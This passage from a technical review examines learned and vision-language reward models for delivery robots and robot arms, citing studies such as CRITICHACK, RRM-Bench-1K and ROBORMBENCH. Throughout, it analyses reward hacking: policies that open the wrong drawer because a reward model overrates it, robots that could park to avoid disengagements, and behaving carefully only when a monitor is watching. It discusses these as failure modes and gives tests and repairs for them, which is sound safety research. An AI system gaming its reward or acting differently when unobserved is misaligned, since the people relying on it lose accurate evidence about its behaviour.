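| VANP, a camera-based policy | 60% | 60% | – |

The first two rows are the fairest test of the reward. Training with the learned reward led to 25 successes in 30 trials, compared with 6 for the hand-written reward, even though the hand-written reward used laser data. The choice of algorithm also mattered, since a second offline algorithm succeeded only 9 times in 30 with the same learned reward. The classical planner with a laser scanner did at least as well outdoors but couldn't detect the glass.

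The paper's headline gains over VANP match the results from the outdoor crossing. One policy had a success rate of 80%, compared with 60% for VANP (a 33.3% relative improvement), and took a 12.9% shorter path. The planner that used the learned reward matched a human driver's path 26.6% more closely, so no single system achieved all three gains.

These trials provide little evidence about gaming. The policy learned from fixed recordings and never drove during training, so it had no chance to find behaviour that the reward model overrates. The reward model receives only the current image, and the researchers report that their robot sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of view. A robot learning online might find that looking away from people removes the penalty for being near them. It might also stop short of its goal. If its predicted path ends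 1 m away and points in the right direction, the hand-written terms subtract only 0.2 points, so the robot would gain reward by waiting there whenever the learned reward is above 1.

### Comparing paths on the same image

*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group as *HALO*, asked people to compare actual paths. Each of its 187,920 camera images showed four possible paths: the one the human driver took, copies of it rotated to the left and right, and one based on an annotator's hint about which side to favour. Eight annotators produced 1.1 million comparisons. At two seconds each, that is more than 600 hours of work, which helps explain the interest in pretrained models that could make these judgements instead. Two annotators labelled each scene and agreed 79.3% of the time.

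The annotators sometimes preferred an alternative to the recorded path. Human driving contains joystick noise, delayed reactions and personal habits, which a robot trained only to imitate would copy.

Seneviratne and colleagues used the comparisons in two ways. One set of policies imitated the path that won most often. The other trained on a learned reward, with a penalty for straying from the original policy's paths. On a real four-legged robot, imitation raised the average success rate by 28.9 percentage points over policies trained on the recorded paths, and the learned reward raised it by 35.6 points. Collisions fell by 46.4% and interventions by 80.1%. The learned reward therefore helped more than better examples alone. Training on it optimizes against the reward model more directly than *HALO* does, because the algorithm follows the model's gradient to find higher-scoring paths, but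 the penalty limits how far those paths can move. Here too, the robot did not learn while driving.

### Learning from disengagements

A disengagement occurs when a human monitor switches off or overrides a robot's autonomy. Companies have long counted disengagements to measure progress. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used them as training data for a small wheeled robot on residential pavements. A person followed the robot with a remote control, took over whenever it hit something, entered the street or turned into a driveway, and steered it back on to the pavement.

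The learned model takes a camera image and a planned series of steering commands, and predicts the probability of a disengagement after each command. At every step, a planner compares thousands of possible series and chooses the one with the lowest cost:

cost = Σ [predicted probability of disengagement + α × (difference from the desired heading)²]

The training data covered 17.4 km and six hours of driving, with 1,926 disengagements, or one every 9 m. Because most of the driving was uneventful, half of each training batch consisted of sequences that ended in a disengagement.

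On 2.3 km of new pavement, the robot averaged 87.5 m between disengagements. A policy that imitated the successful parts of the same data averaged 13.4 m. A reinforcement-learning method that received −1 for each disengagement averaged 2.0 m, but Kahn and colleagues had to reimplement it and could not reproduce its original conditions. In a further test on 1.3 km of pavement, the distance rose from 101.2 m to 218.3 m after the model had trained on its own first run there, which means disengagements fell from roughly 13 to 6. Because both runs covered the same stretch, the result is stronger evidence that the robot can learn a route than that it improves in general.

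Kahn and colleagues write that the robot doesn't need to know its task, because the disengagements define the task. This worked partly because the robot could only steer. The pavements had no junctions, so α was zero and the cost function consisted only of predicted disengagements. A robot that also controlled its speed could reduce this cost almost to zero by parking, unless the monitor treated parking as a failure.

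### Late, inconsistent and absent monitors

Zhu and colleagues give the example of a robot that drifts off its path towards a tree. If the monitor takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid trees at the last moment, but not how to stay on the path.

The study models a monitor as someone who adds up the robot's recent errors and takes over when the total passes a threshold. If the delivery robot drifts by one unit of error per step, an attentive monitor with a threshold of 5 takes over after about half a second. A distracted monitor with a threshold of 30 takes three seconds, by which time the robot has travelled 3 m and any of 30 steps might have caused the problem. Delays can also grow as the robot improves, because monitors begin to trust it to recover. Some people supervising the study's simulated robots reacted too late to prevent a crash, even though nobody had asked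 them to delay.

The proposed remedy is for monitors to estimate afterwards how late they intervened. If one stretch of driving made a tolerant monitor take over and a stricter monitor let another stretch continue, the program can infer that the first stretch was worse. It learns a penalty for each action from many such comparisons. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this led to fewer crashes than methods that ignored the delay.

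Real corrections show similar problems. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) found that many people intervened very late, and that their decision to intervene depended on how the robot had been moving as well as on where it was. A reward model that sees one image at a time cannot reproduce a decision that depends on earlier motion. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions significantly affected learning on real robots. Its researchers wrote a procedure for when to step in and used the same operator throughout, but they concede that people can't follow the procedure strictly. Timing would vary more in a building where three shifts of receptionists make the corrections.

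Missed interventions do less harm if they are spread evenly. If the robot cuts somebody off on 10% of its trips and the monitor catches four cases in ten, the logged rate is only 4%, but a policy that cuts people off more often still has a higher logged rate. This ranking can change when the monitor pays more attention in some places than others. A monitor who watches the lobby but reads messages while the robot is in the corridor teaches it that anything is acceptable there. If the robot's camera can see the monitor, the policy may learn to drive carefully only when the monitor is in view. The operator should therefore record when somebody is watching and leave unwatched steps out of the training data, as with the blind spots of ceiling cameras.

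### Repairing a hand-written reward

Learning a reward from nothing discards what the operator already knows, for example that the robot should arrive soon. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a hand-written proxy and learn only a correction g:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, Preference-Based Reward Repair trains a policy on the current reward, collects trips from that policy and a reference policy, asks which trip in each pair is better, and refits g to all the answers so far. Like *Inverse Reward Design*, it treats the written reward as useful but fallible.

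The loss for fitting g has three parts. The first is the Bradley–Terry loss, which makes the repaired reward agree with the answers. The second keeps g close to zero on pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly. The third keeps g close to zero on the better trip in pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, so that the correction falls on the worse trip.

Under the earlier proxy of −1 per step, the clean 40-second trip scores 100 points less than the 30-second trip that brushes a visitor, although the operator prefers the clean one. Subtracting 102 points from the faster trip or adding 102 to the clean one would fit the operator's preference equally well, but the third part of the loss favours subtraction. Adding points to the better trip often rewards the reference policy's habits, which may be mediocre. In one test, leaving out the second and third parts of the loss led the agent to copy the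 reference policy and stop exploring.

The paper proves that, for a version of the method with extra exploration, the total shortfall against the best policy grows no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks. This proof assumes that returns are linear in known features. The main experiments used a simpler version without the extra exploration. For that version, the paper proves that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it does at least as well as the reference policy. This second proof assumes error-free answers about every pair of possible trips, and the guarantee means little if the reference policy is poor.

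The tests used versions of the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato-watering simulations described earlier. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 answers, which came from the true reward with some random errors. Repair matched or beat every alternative in all four simulations. After two rounds it was well ahead in three of them, and in the traffic simulation it was level with learning a reward from scratch.

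A reward learned from scratch can go wrong, as it did in the tomato task. The true reward counted only the first visit to each tomato, but after 1,800 comparisons the reward model had learned to reward being on a tomato square, and the agent stayed on one square forever.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found limits to repair. In the tomato task, performance dropped when they made the answers noisier, so that a pair people would have judged correctly 90% of the time was judged correctly only 75% of the time. Repair also did not reach near-optimal performance in that task when the starting proxy was random. When they trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair, results held or improved in traffic and pandemic control but eventually deteriorated in glucose control. They recommend training for about as long as during the repair, which is awkward for a robot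 that is supposed to keep learning.

The smallest of these rounds might be feasible on hardware. It needs 19 trips from each policy, or 19 minutes of driving for the delivery robot, plus an hour of judging if each of the 361 comparisons takes ten seconds. Every round also requires a new training run. Worse, people can correct a fault in the reward only after the robot has behaved badly because of it, so the early rounds should take place in a simulator. A random reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one in the simulations, but nobody should run a random policy on a real robot in a lobby.

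### Learning without a reward function

*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) removes the reward function. A supervisor watches the robot, takes over with a joystick when necessary, and hands control back. Nobody has to write a reward, choose its weights or find sensors to measure it, and the supervisor can prevent collisions during training.

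Three rules replace the reward:

- When the supervisor takes over, the value Q of the supervisor's action moves towards +1, and the value of the action the robot had proposed moves towards −1.
- At every step, including those without an intervention, the value of an action moves towards γ times the best value available in the next state.
- The policy learns to choose actions with high values and to imitate the supervisor's actions.

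The experiments used a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a wheeled delivery robot from Coco Robotics. Each training run had 2,000 steps at five steps a second, which is about seven minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including overheads. In one task, the delivery robot had to move along a corridor 20 m long and 2.5 m wide, using colour and depth images. The comparison policy learned by imitating a similar amount of human driving. Each reported result covers 20 trials.

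| Corridor test | Imitation | Learning from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 25% | 100% |
| Avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Stop for a person who appears suddenly | 60% | 100% |

In the other task, both robots had to follow a person from about 4 m away. The Go2 succeeded in all 100 of its trials. Twenty of those included a sharp turn that nobody had shown it, and imitation failed in all 20.

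These results are impressive for seven minutes of human effort. But 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%, which is far too high for a robot that must stop in front of visitors. The physical tests did not include a method with a reward function. In simulation, two such methods had learned almost nothing after 40,000 steps, but the artificial supervisor in that experiment had itself trained with a reward for 20 million steps. The tasks were also short, and Peng and colleagues leave longer journeys to a given goal to future work.

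Even without a reward, the policy is still trained to maximise Q. If the robot drives towards a chair and the supervisor then corrects it, the correction has a value near +1. With γ = 0.99, the second rule therefore pulls the value of the preceding action towards 0.99, even though that action led to the problem. Frequent, early interventions limit this error because they mark the approach itself as wrong. If the supervisor is slow to intervene, the robot may learn to recover from its mistakes but keep making them.

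The method also assumes that the supervisor's actions are optimal and that anything the supervisor allows is acceptable. A supervisor who always yields too late will teach the robot to do the same. The robot also has no measure of performance that would let it improve on the supervisor, as the car in *FastRLAP* did when it beat its slow demonstration lap.

*Q-OIL* (2026) analysed real corrections on robot arms and found that they were often suboptimal and could conflict with what the robot was learning. It therefore keeps a task reward, adds a bonus to the steps that a person corrects, and prevents that bonus from spreading to other steps. In real and simulated arm tasks with human participants, robots learned faster and needed less help. As interventions become rarer, the bonus loses its influence and the robot goes back to maximising the task reward, even where that reward is wrong.

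## Pretrained vision-language models as reward functions

A pretrained vision-language model is a neural network that has learned from very large collections of images and text, so it can often recognise a reception desk or an open drawer without further training. To use it as a reward function, an engineer gives it frames from the robot's camera and an instruction such as "take the parcel to the reception desk", and a program turns the model's output into a number. A single model could then score many tasks without a new formula, sensors or human labels for each one.

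Most tests of vision-language rewards use robot arms. Navigation researchers can often use something simpler, because the distance left to the goal is a good measure of progress. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) computes its reward from the distance left along an expert's path and the distance to the nearest obstacle, which it reads from the simulator. *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) also relies on distances. *Progress-Think* (2025) comes closer to a vision-language reward, because its model estimates from camera images how much of a route instruction the robot has completed, and this estimate guides the policy. *HALO* used a pretrained vision network, but its reward came from human annotations. Evidence on how vision-language rewards fail therefore comes mainly from arms, which usually work in front of a camera that shows the whole scene, while a delivery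 robot's camera shows only what is in front of it.

### Four outputs called reward

The simplest methods leave the pretrained model unchanged. Some turn the image and the instruction into lists of numbers and use their similarity as the reward, much as *AllDayNav* does with two images. TOPReward asks the model whether the task is complete and uses the probability that it answers "true" as the reward. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that such scores are not calibrated, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 may represent much more or much less progress than a rise from 0.7 to 0.8. Other methods train the model further on robot videos.

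These models also differ in what their output means. The table uses the example of a delivery robot that has driven 25 m of its 30 m trip and is stuck between two chairs.

| Output | Question it answers | Correct output for the stuck robot |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Is the task complete? | 0 |
| Progress | How much of the task is complete? | About 0.83 |
| Preference | Which of two trips is better? | Better than a trip that ended in the corridor |
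| Expected return | How much reward will this policy still collect? | High if the policy can back out, low if it can't |

Confusing these outputs can produce a bad reward even from an accurate model. If the robot receives its progress score as a reward at every step, it gets 0.83 per step for staying between the chairs. Rewarding changes in progress, as potential-based shaping does, avoids this. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a model to output such changes directly, along with a signal that the task is done. Preferences are harder to convert into rewards because they give only an order. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) also reports that human preferences between two videos often conflict with the order of the videos' numerical scores.

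*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained three copies of one vision-language model, one to compare two frames, one to estimate progress and one to recognise completion. The progress model learned from 11 evenly spaced frames per demonstration, labelled from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Training reduced its average error from 0.378 to 0.302, but it chose exactly the right label only 13.9% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing. Even so, policies trained on the progress score in simulated arm tasks improved on the imitation policy they started from, and did better than policies trained on the other two scores. However, the labels assume that a later frame always shows more progress, which is false when a robot drops something or gets stuck.

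### *RoboReward* and learning on a real arm

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for these models, with a test on a physical robot. The paper first compares kinds of learned reward on three simulated arm tasks. Policies learned almost as well from a learned progress score as from the true reward, but considerably worse from a learned judgement of success or failure. A reward model's accuracy on held-out videos had a correlation of 0.83 with the performance of the policies trained on it.

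They then built a training set in which each video has a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so the researchers created failures from them. They changed the instruction for a video, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short before the task was finished. RoboArena, a collection of robot trials scored by people, supplied real failures. The training set had 45,072 examples, and people checked all 2,831 test examples.

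Lee and colleagues tested 22 models, including two of their own. Their larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error, 0.665 points on the five-point scale. The average error was 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, 0.811 for GPT-5 and 0.906 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics. These three models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current models.

The overall score probably also overstates RoboReward's accuracy, because much of the test set contains the same kinds of artificial failure as its training set. On the RoboArena videos, where failures occurred naturally, further training reduced the 8B model's error only from 0.847 to 0.768. Training on artificial failures helped the smaller model recognise other artificial failures, but not the natural ones in RoboArena. Removing them from its training data raised its overall error from 0.845 to 1.450 but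 hardly changed its error on RoboArena (0.806 with them and 0.797 without).

In the physical test, a WidowX arm had to move a toy monkey onto a towel and open a drawer. A pretrained policy was fine-tuned on each task for 6,000 steps, with one reward at the end of each attempt. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
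| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly helped, and nobody had to score the attempts. The comparison with human rewards is less certain. If the two policies for moving the monkey were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed (50% versus 75%) would occur by chance about one time in five. Training also lasted only 6,000 steps, or roughly 90 full-length attempts of 70 steps each, which gives a policy little opportunity to find behaviour that the model overrates.

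### Scores that follow the clock

A progress score can look accurate on successful videos just by rising with time. Suppose a program ignores a delivery robot's camera and outputs the elapsed time divided by 30 seconds. On a normal 30-second trip, the output matches the robot's progress. If the robot gets stuck after ten seconds, the output still rises to 1.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, surveyed 114 methods and built a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, that separates progress from the passage of time. It contains 1,117 videos of learned policies at work on five real robots, all with one or two arms. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone, and whether each camera view showed enough to judge it. Four sets of videos test specific difficulties:

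- The robot makes the right movement without the intended effect, such as wiping a table but leaving the stain.
- It handles an object successfully but uses the wrong object or destination.
- It achieves something and then undoes it.
- The camera doesn't show the decisive part of the scene.

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, of which 19 were specialised reward models. The best were good at judging finished attempts. For each of the top three, the highest final score picked out the most complete attempt at a task in at least three-quarters of cases, compared with fewer than half for a random choice.

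Scores during an attempt were much less reliable. The table shows results for five evaluators and a clock on single-camera videos. A fall is a moment when the task state gets worse.

| Evaluator | Correlation with time on successful videos | Rank agreement on final outcomes | Falls detected | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
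| Flora-Rewarder 27B | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| VLAC-Cut 30B | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, shown the whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |
| Clock only | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | – |

The clock scores best on the first measure, which researchers often use to evaluate progress models, but it cannot recognise failure. On videos where the robot lost progress or never finished, nearly two-thirds of the evaluators gave scores that usually correlated more closely with elapsed time than with the state of the task. In one video, the robot knocked over a shelf after 19.6 seconds and lost all its progress. Five of nine evaluators lowered their scores, but two ended with higher scores than before the accident. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward, which Lee and colleagues designed to grade complete attempts.

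General-purpose models fairly often detected when the robot dropped an object, but rarely when it put one in the wrong place. Unlike a drop, a wrong placement looks like success unless the model checks it against the instruction.

When the camera view hid important evidence, nearly every evaluator became less accurate, and none indicated that the evidence was insufficient. Even with no task evidence in view, most evaluators that compared two images reported progress. This is partly because none of the tested interfaces allowed an answer such as "cannot tell". An engineer could add that option for a general-purpose model, but would have to test whether the model used it correctly. Adding cameras is a more direct remedy. For the five evaluators with a separate input for each camera, two extra views more than made up for a poor main view.

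### Unsafe behaviour with a high score

Liang and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same weakness, in which the missed failures included unsafe contact. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models with people's ratings of real robot trials from RoboArena. They checked whether each model's total reward ranked pairs of trials in the same order as people's scores. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for pick-and-place tasks but only 52% to 62% for tool use; guessing would give 50%.

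In one of the researchers' own videos, a robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it down without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, but all three models kept giving high rewards as the lid approached the table. In another video, a robot spilled nuts beside a plate while pouring, and two of the models kept raising their scores.

Tian and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of failures in the training data. To test this, they gave one model examples of failure before it scored new videos. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step scores for those videos improved it by about 10% on the hardest ones. Because the examples came from the same tasks as the evaluation, the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

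One objection is that a camera can't register force or touch, so more failure videos would not solve the problem. Tian and colleagues reply that people judged these trials accurately without force or touch information. That is a good answer for a lid that visibly hits a bowl, but a weaker one for a delivery robot that brushes somebody's coat. Tian and colleagues leave navigation to future work.

### The same video with different instructions

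A reward model should give a video the same score however the operator phrases the instruction. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon et al., 2026) tested this with 2,390 real-robot attempts and 21,673 paraphrases, about nine per attempt. In one example, a model scored the same video 1 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

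The next table shows how often a model gave the same attempt a failing score of 1 or 2 under one wording and a passing score of 4 or 5 under another.

| Model | New words | New sentence structure | Goal described instead of action, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward 8B | 3% | 10% | 11% |
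| RoboReward 4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |

A single contradiction among nine paraphrases counts, so the chance that any particular paraphrase reverses the verdict is lower than the reported rate. For GPT-5.1, that chance was about 10% in the last column. Jeung and colleagues took their videos from RoboReward's own benchmark, so its advantage may be smaller on other data. Larger general-purpose models were not reliably more stable.

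If a model's scores depend on how the instruction is worded, changing the wording from trip to trip adds noise to the reward. Keeping one wording avoids that noise, but the scores may still be wrong, and the policy can learn to exploit the error. The operator could check for this sensitivity before training by scoring the same recorded trips with several wordings, which takes no robot time.

### Training against a visual reward

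None of these benchmarks trains a policy, so they don't show whether policy learning makes a model's errors more frequent. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated arm that had to open the middle of several drawers. Its policy had learned from demonstrations and succeeded in 17.2% of attempts. Another 14.1% were what the paper calls wrong-object failures, in which the arm failed to open the middle drawer but opened the upper one further.

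The researchers trained the policy for 5,040 attempts per run. The reward was the probability of success estimated by Robometer, a specialised reward model, from eight frames of each attempt. The control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but the reward was the simulator's true completion signal. The researchers did five training runs with each reward. They classified the results from the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, which Robometer never received.

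The trained policies also ran on a physical Franka arm without further learning, for 120 trials per reward. The table includes a repaired reward, "re-rendered Robometer", which hides changes to the other drawers.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Physical arm: success | Physical arm: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
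| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| True completion | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer as the reward raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. Training with the true completion signal raised successes at least as much and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged, so the Robometer reward caused the additional failures, not the task or the algorithm. RoboReward 8B also raised both, successes by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures by 11.6. On the physical arm, training with Robometer almost tripled wrong-object failures.

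Whether the Robometer policy is better than the original depends on how bad it is to open the wrong drawer. If a success is worth 1 and an ordinary failure 0, the Robometer policy is worse for the operator when opening the wrong drawer is worth less than about −0.94. Delivering a parcel to a stranger could easily be worse than never getting it out of the corridor.

### Why both usual checks passed

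Engineers commonly check whether a reward model scores successes higher than failures, and whether the success rate rises during training. Here the success rate did rise. For the first check, Luo and colleagues measured the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. This probability was 0.850, where 0.5 would be chance, but only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

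The good overall figure arose because wrong-object failures made up only 17% of all failures. In the other 83%, the robot usually made little progress, and a success outscored such a failure with a probability of about 0.91. Averaging the two gives

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

Training made wrong-object failures more frequent because they scored far above the average attempt. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. The researchers explain the effect with a standard result for policies that maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best such policy multiplies the original probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to

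e^(r/β)

where r is the attempt's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With a weak push from the reward (a large β), an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward is above the average of the attempts it can replace.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every success scores 0.64, every wrong-object failure 0.61 and every other failure 0.18, with β = 0.5. The three factors are 3.60, 3.39 and 1.43. After the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, successes rise from 17% to 30%, wrong-object failures rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-object failures become more likely even though successes have the highest score.

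The average rewards to compare are those of outcomes the policy can exchange for one another. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube but often chose a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaced stacking the right one. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-cube stacks would increase in only one of three arrangements, the one where they scored higher on average (0.67) than correct stacks (0.55). Training increased wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

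### Testing and repairing the reward before training

Engineers can use the same calculation as a test before training. They run the starting policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and compare the average scores of the three groups. In these nine studies, the test needed 120 to 512 attempts and its prediction was correct every time. The researchers made seven of the nine predictions in advance. On a physical robot, a person could label the videos.

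If the test predicts a problem, training more gently only delays it. Subtracting the score for an instruction that named the wrong drawer didn't work either. Setting the reward to zero whenever another drawer moved also failed, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

Re-rendering removed the increase in wrong-object failures in both tasks, and the benefit carried over to the physical arm. After each attempt, the program copied the final state of the simulator, put every object not named in the instruction back in its original position, and rendered new images for Robometer to score. Attempts that had opened only the upper drawer now appeared to have achieved nothing, and their average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19. The method needs no human labels, but it requires a simulator in which the program can move objects back.

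These experiments cover two simulated tasks, and the researchers repeated only one of them on hardware. The policies didn't learn on the physical arm. The results show that rising success can hide a growing fault, but not how often this happens in other tasks.

### Wrong doors, glass walls and people out of view

Navigation has close counterparts to these failures. The examples below are inferences from the arm experiments, not results from tests on mobile robots.

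Suppose the delivery robot has to reach one of two similar doors. In 100 early trips, it reaches the right door 20 times, with an average score of 0.8, and the wrong door 15 times, with an average of 0.75. It gets stuck 65 times, with an average of 0.2. Trips to either door score above the overall average of 0.40, so under Luo and colleagues' rule, training would make both more frequent. Re-rendering would not help, because only the robot has moved. But if the doors are 6 m apart and the robot's position estimate is accurate to within 1 m, it can use a map to tell them apart. The pre-training test is also practical, since 120 trips take about three hours if each lasts 30 seconds and the return takes a minute.

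A goal behind glass could cause a different error. Suppose the robot stops at a glass wall 2 m from the desk, but the route round the wall is another 15 m. The desk fills much of the camera image, and the model gives a success score of 0.9. Driving round the wall would earn a score of 1 after another 150 steps, discounted to 0.86 with γ = 0.999, so the robot would earn more by stopping at the glass. Again, the remaining distance on a map would reveal the mistake, provided the map shows the wall.

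Harm to people is harder to check with a map. A model that receives eight evenly spaced frames from a 30-second trip gets one about every four seconds, but the robot can pass somebody in two, so that person may not appear in any frame. Even with every frame, a forward-facing camera would miss a visitor whose foot the robot's rear wheel hits during a turn. Given the results of RRM-Bench-1K, the operator should expect the model to report progress in such a case rather than flag that evidence is missing. The reward for avoiding contact would have to come from sensors that cover the robot's sides and back.
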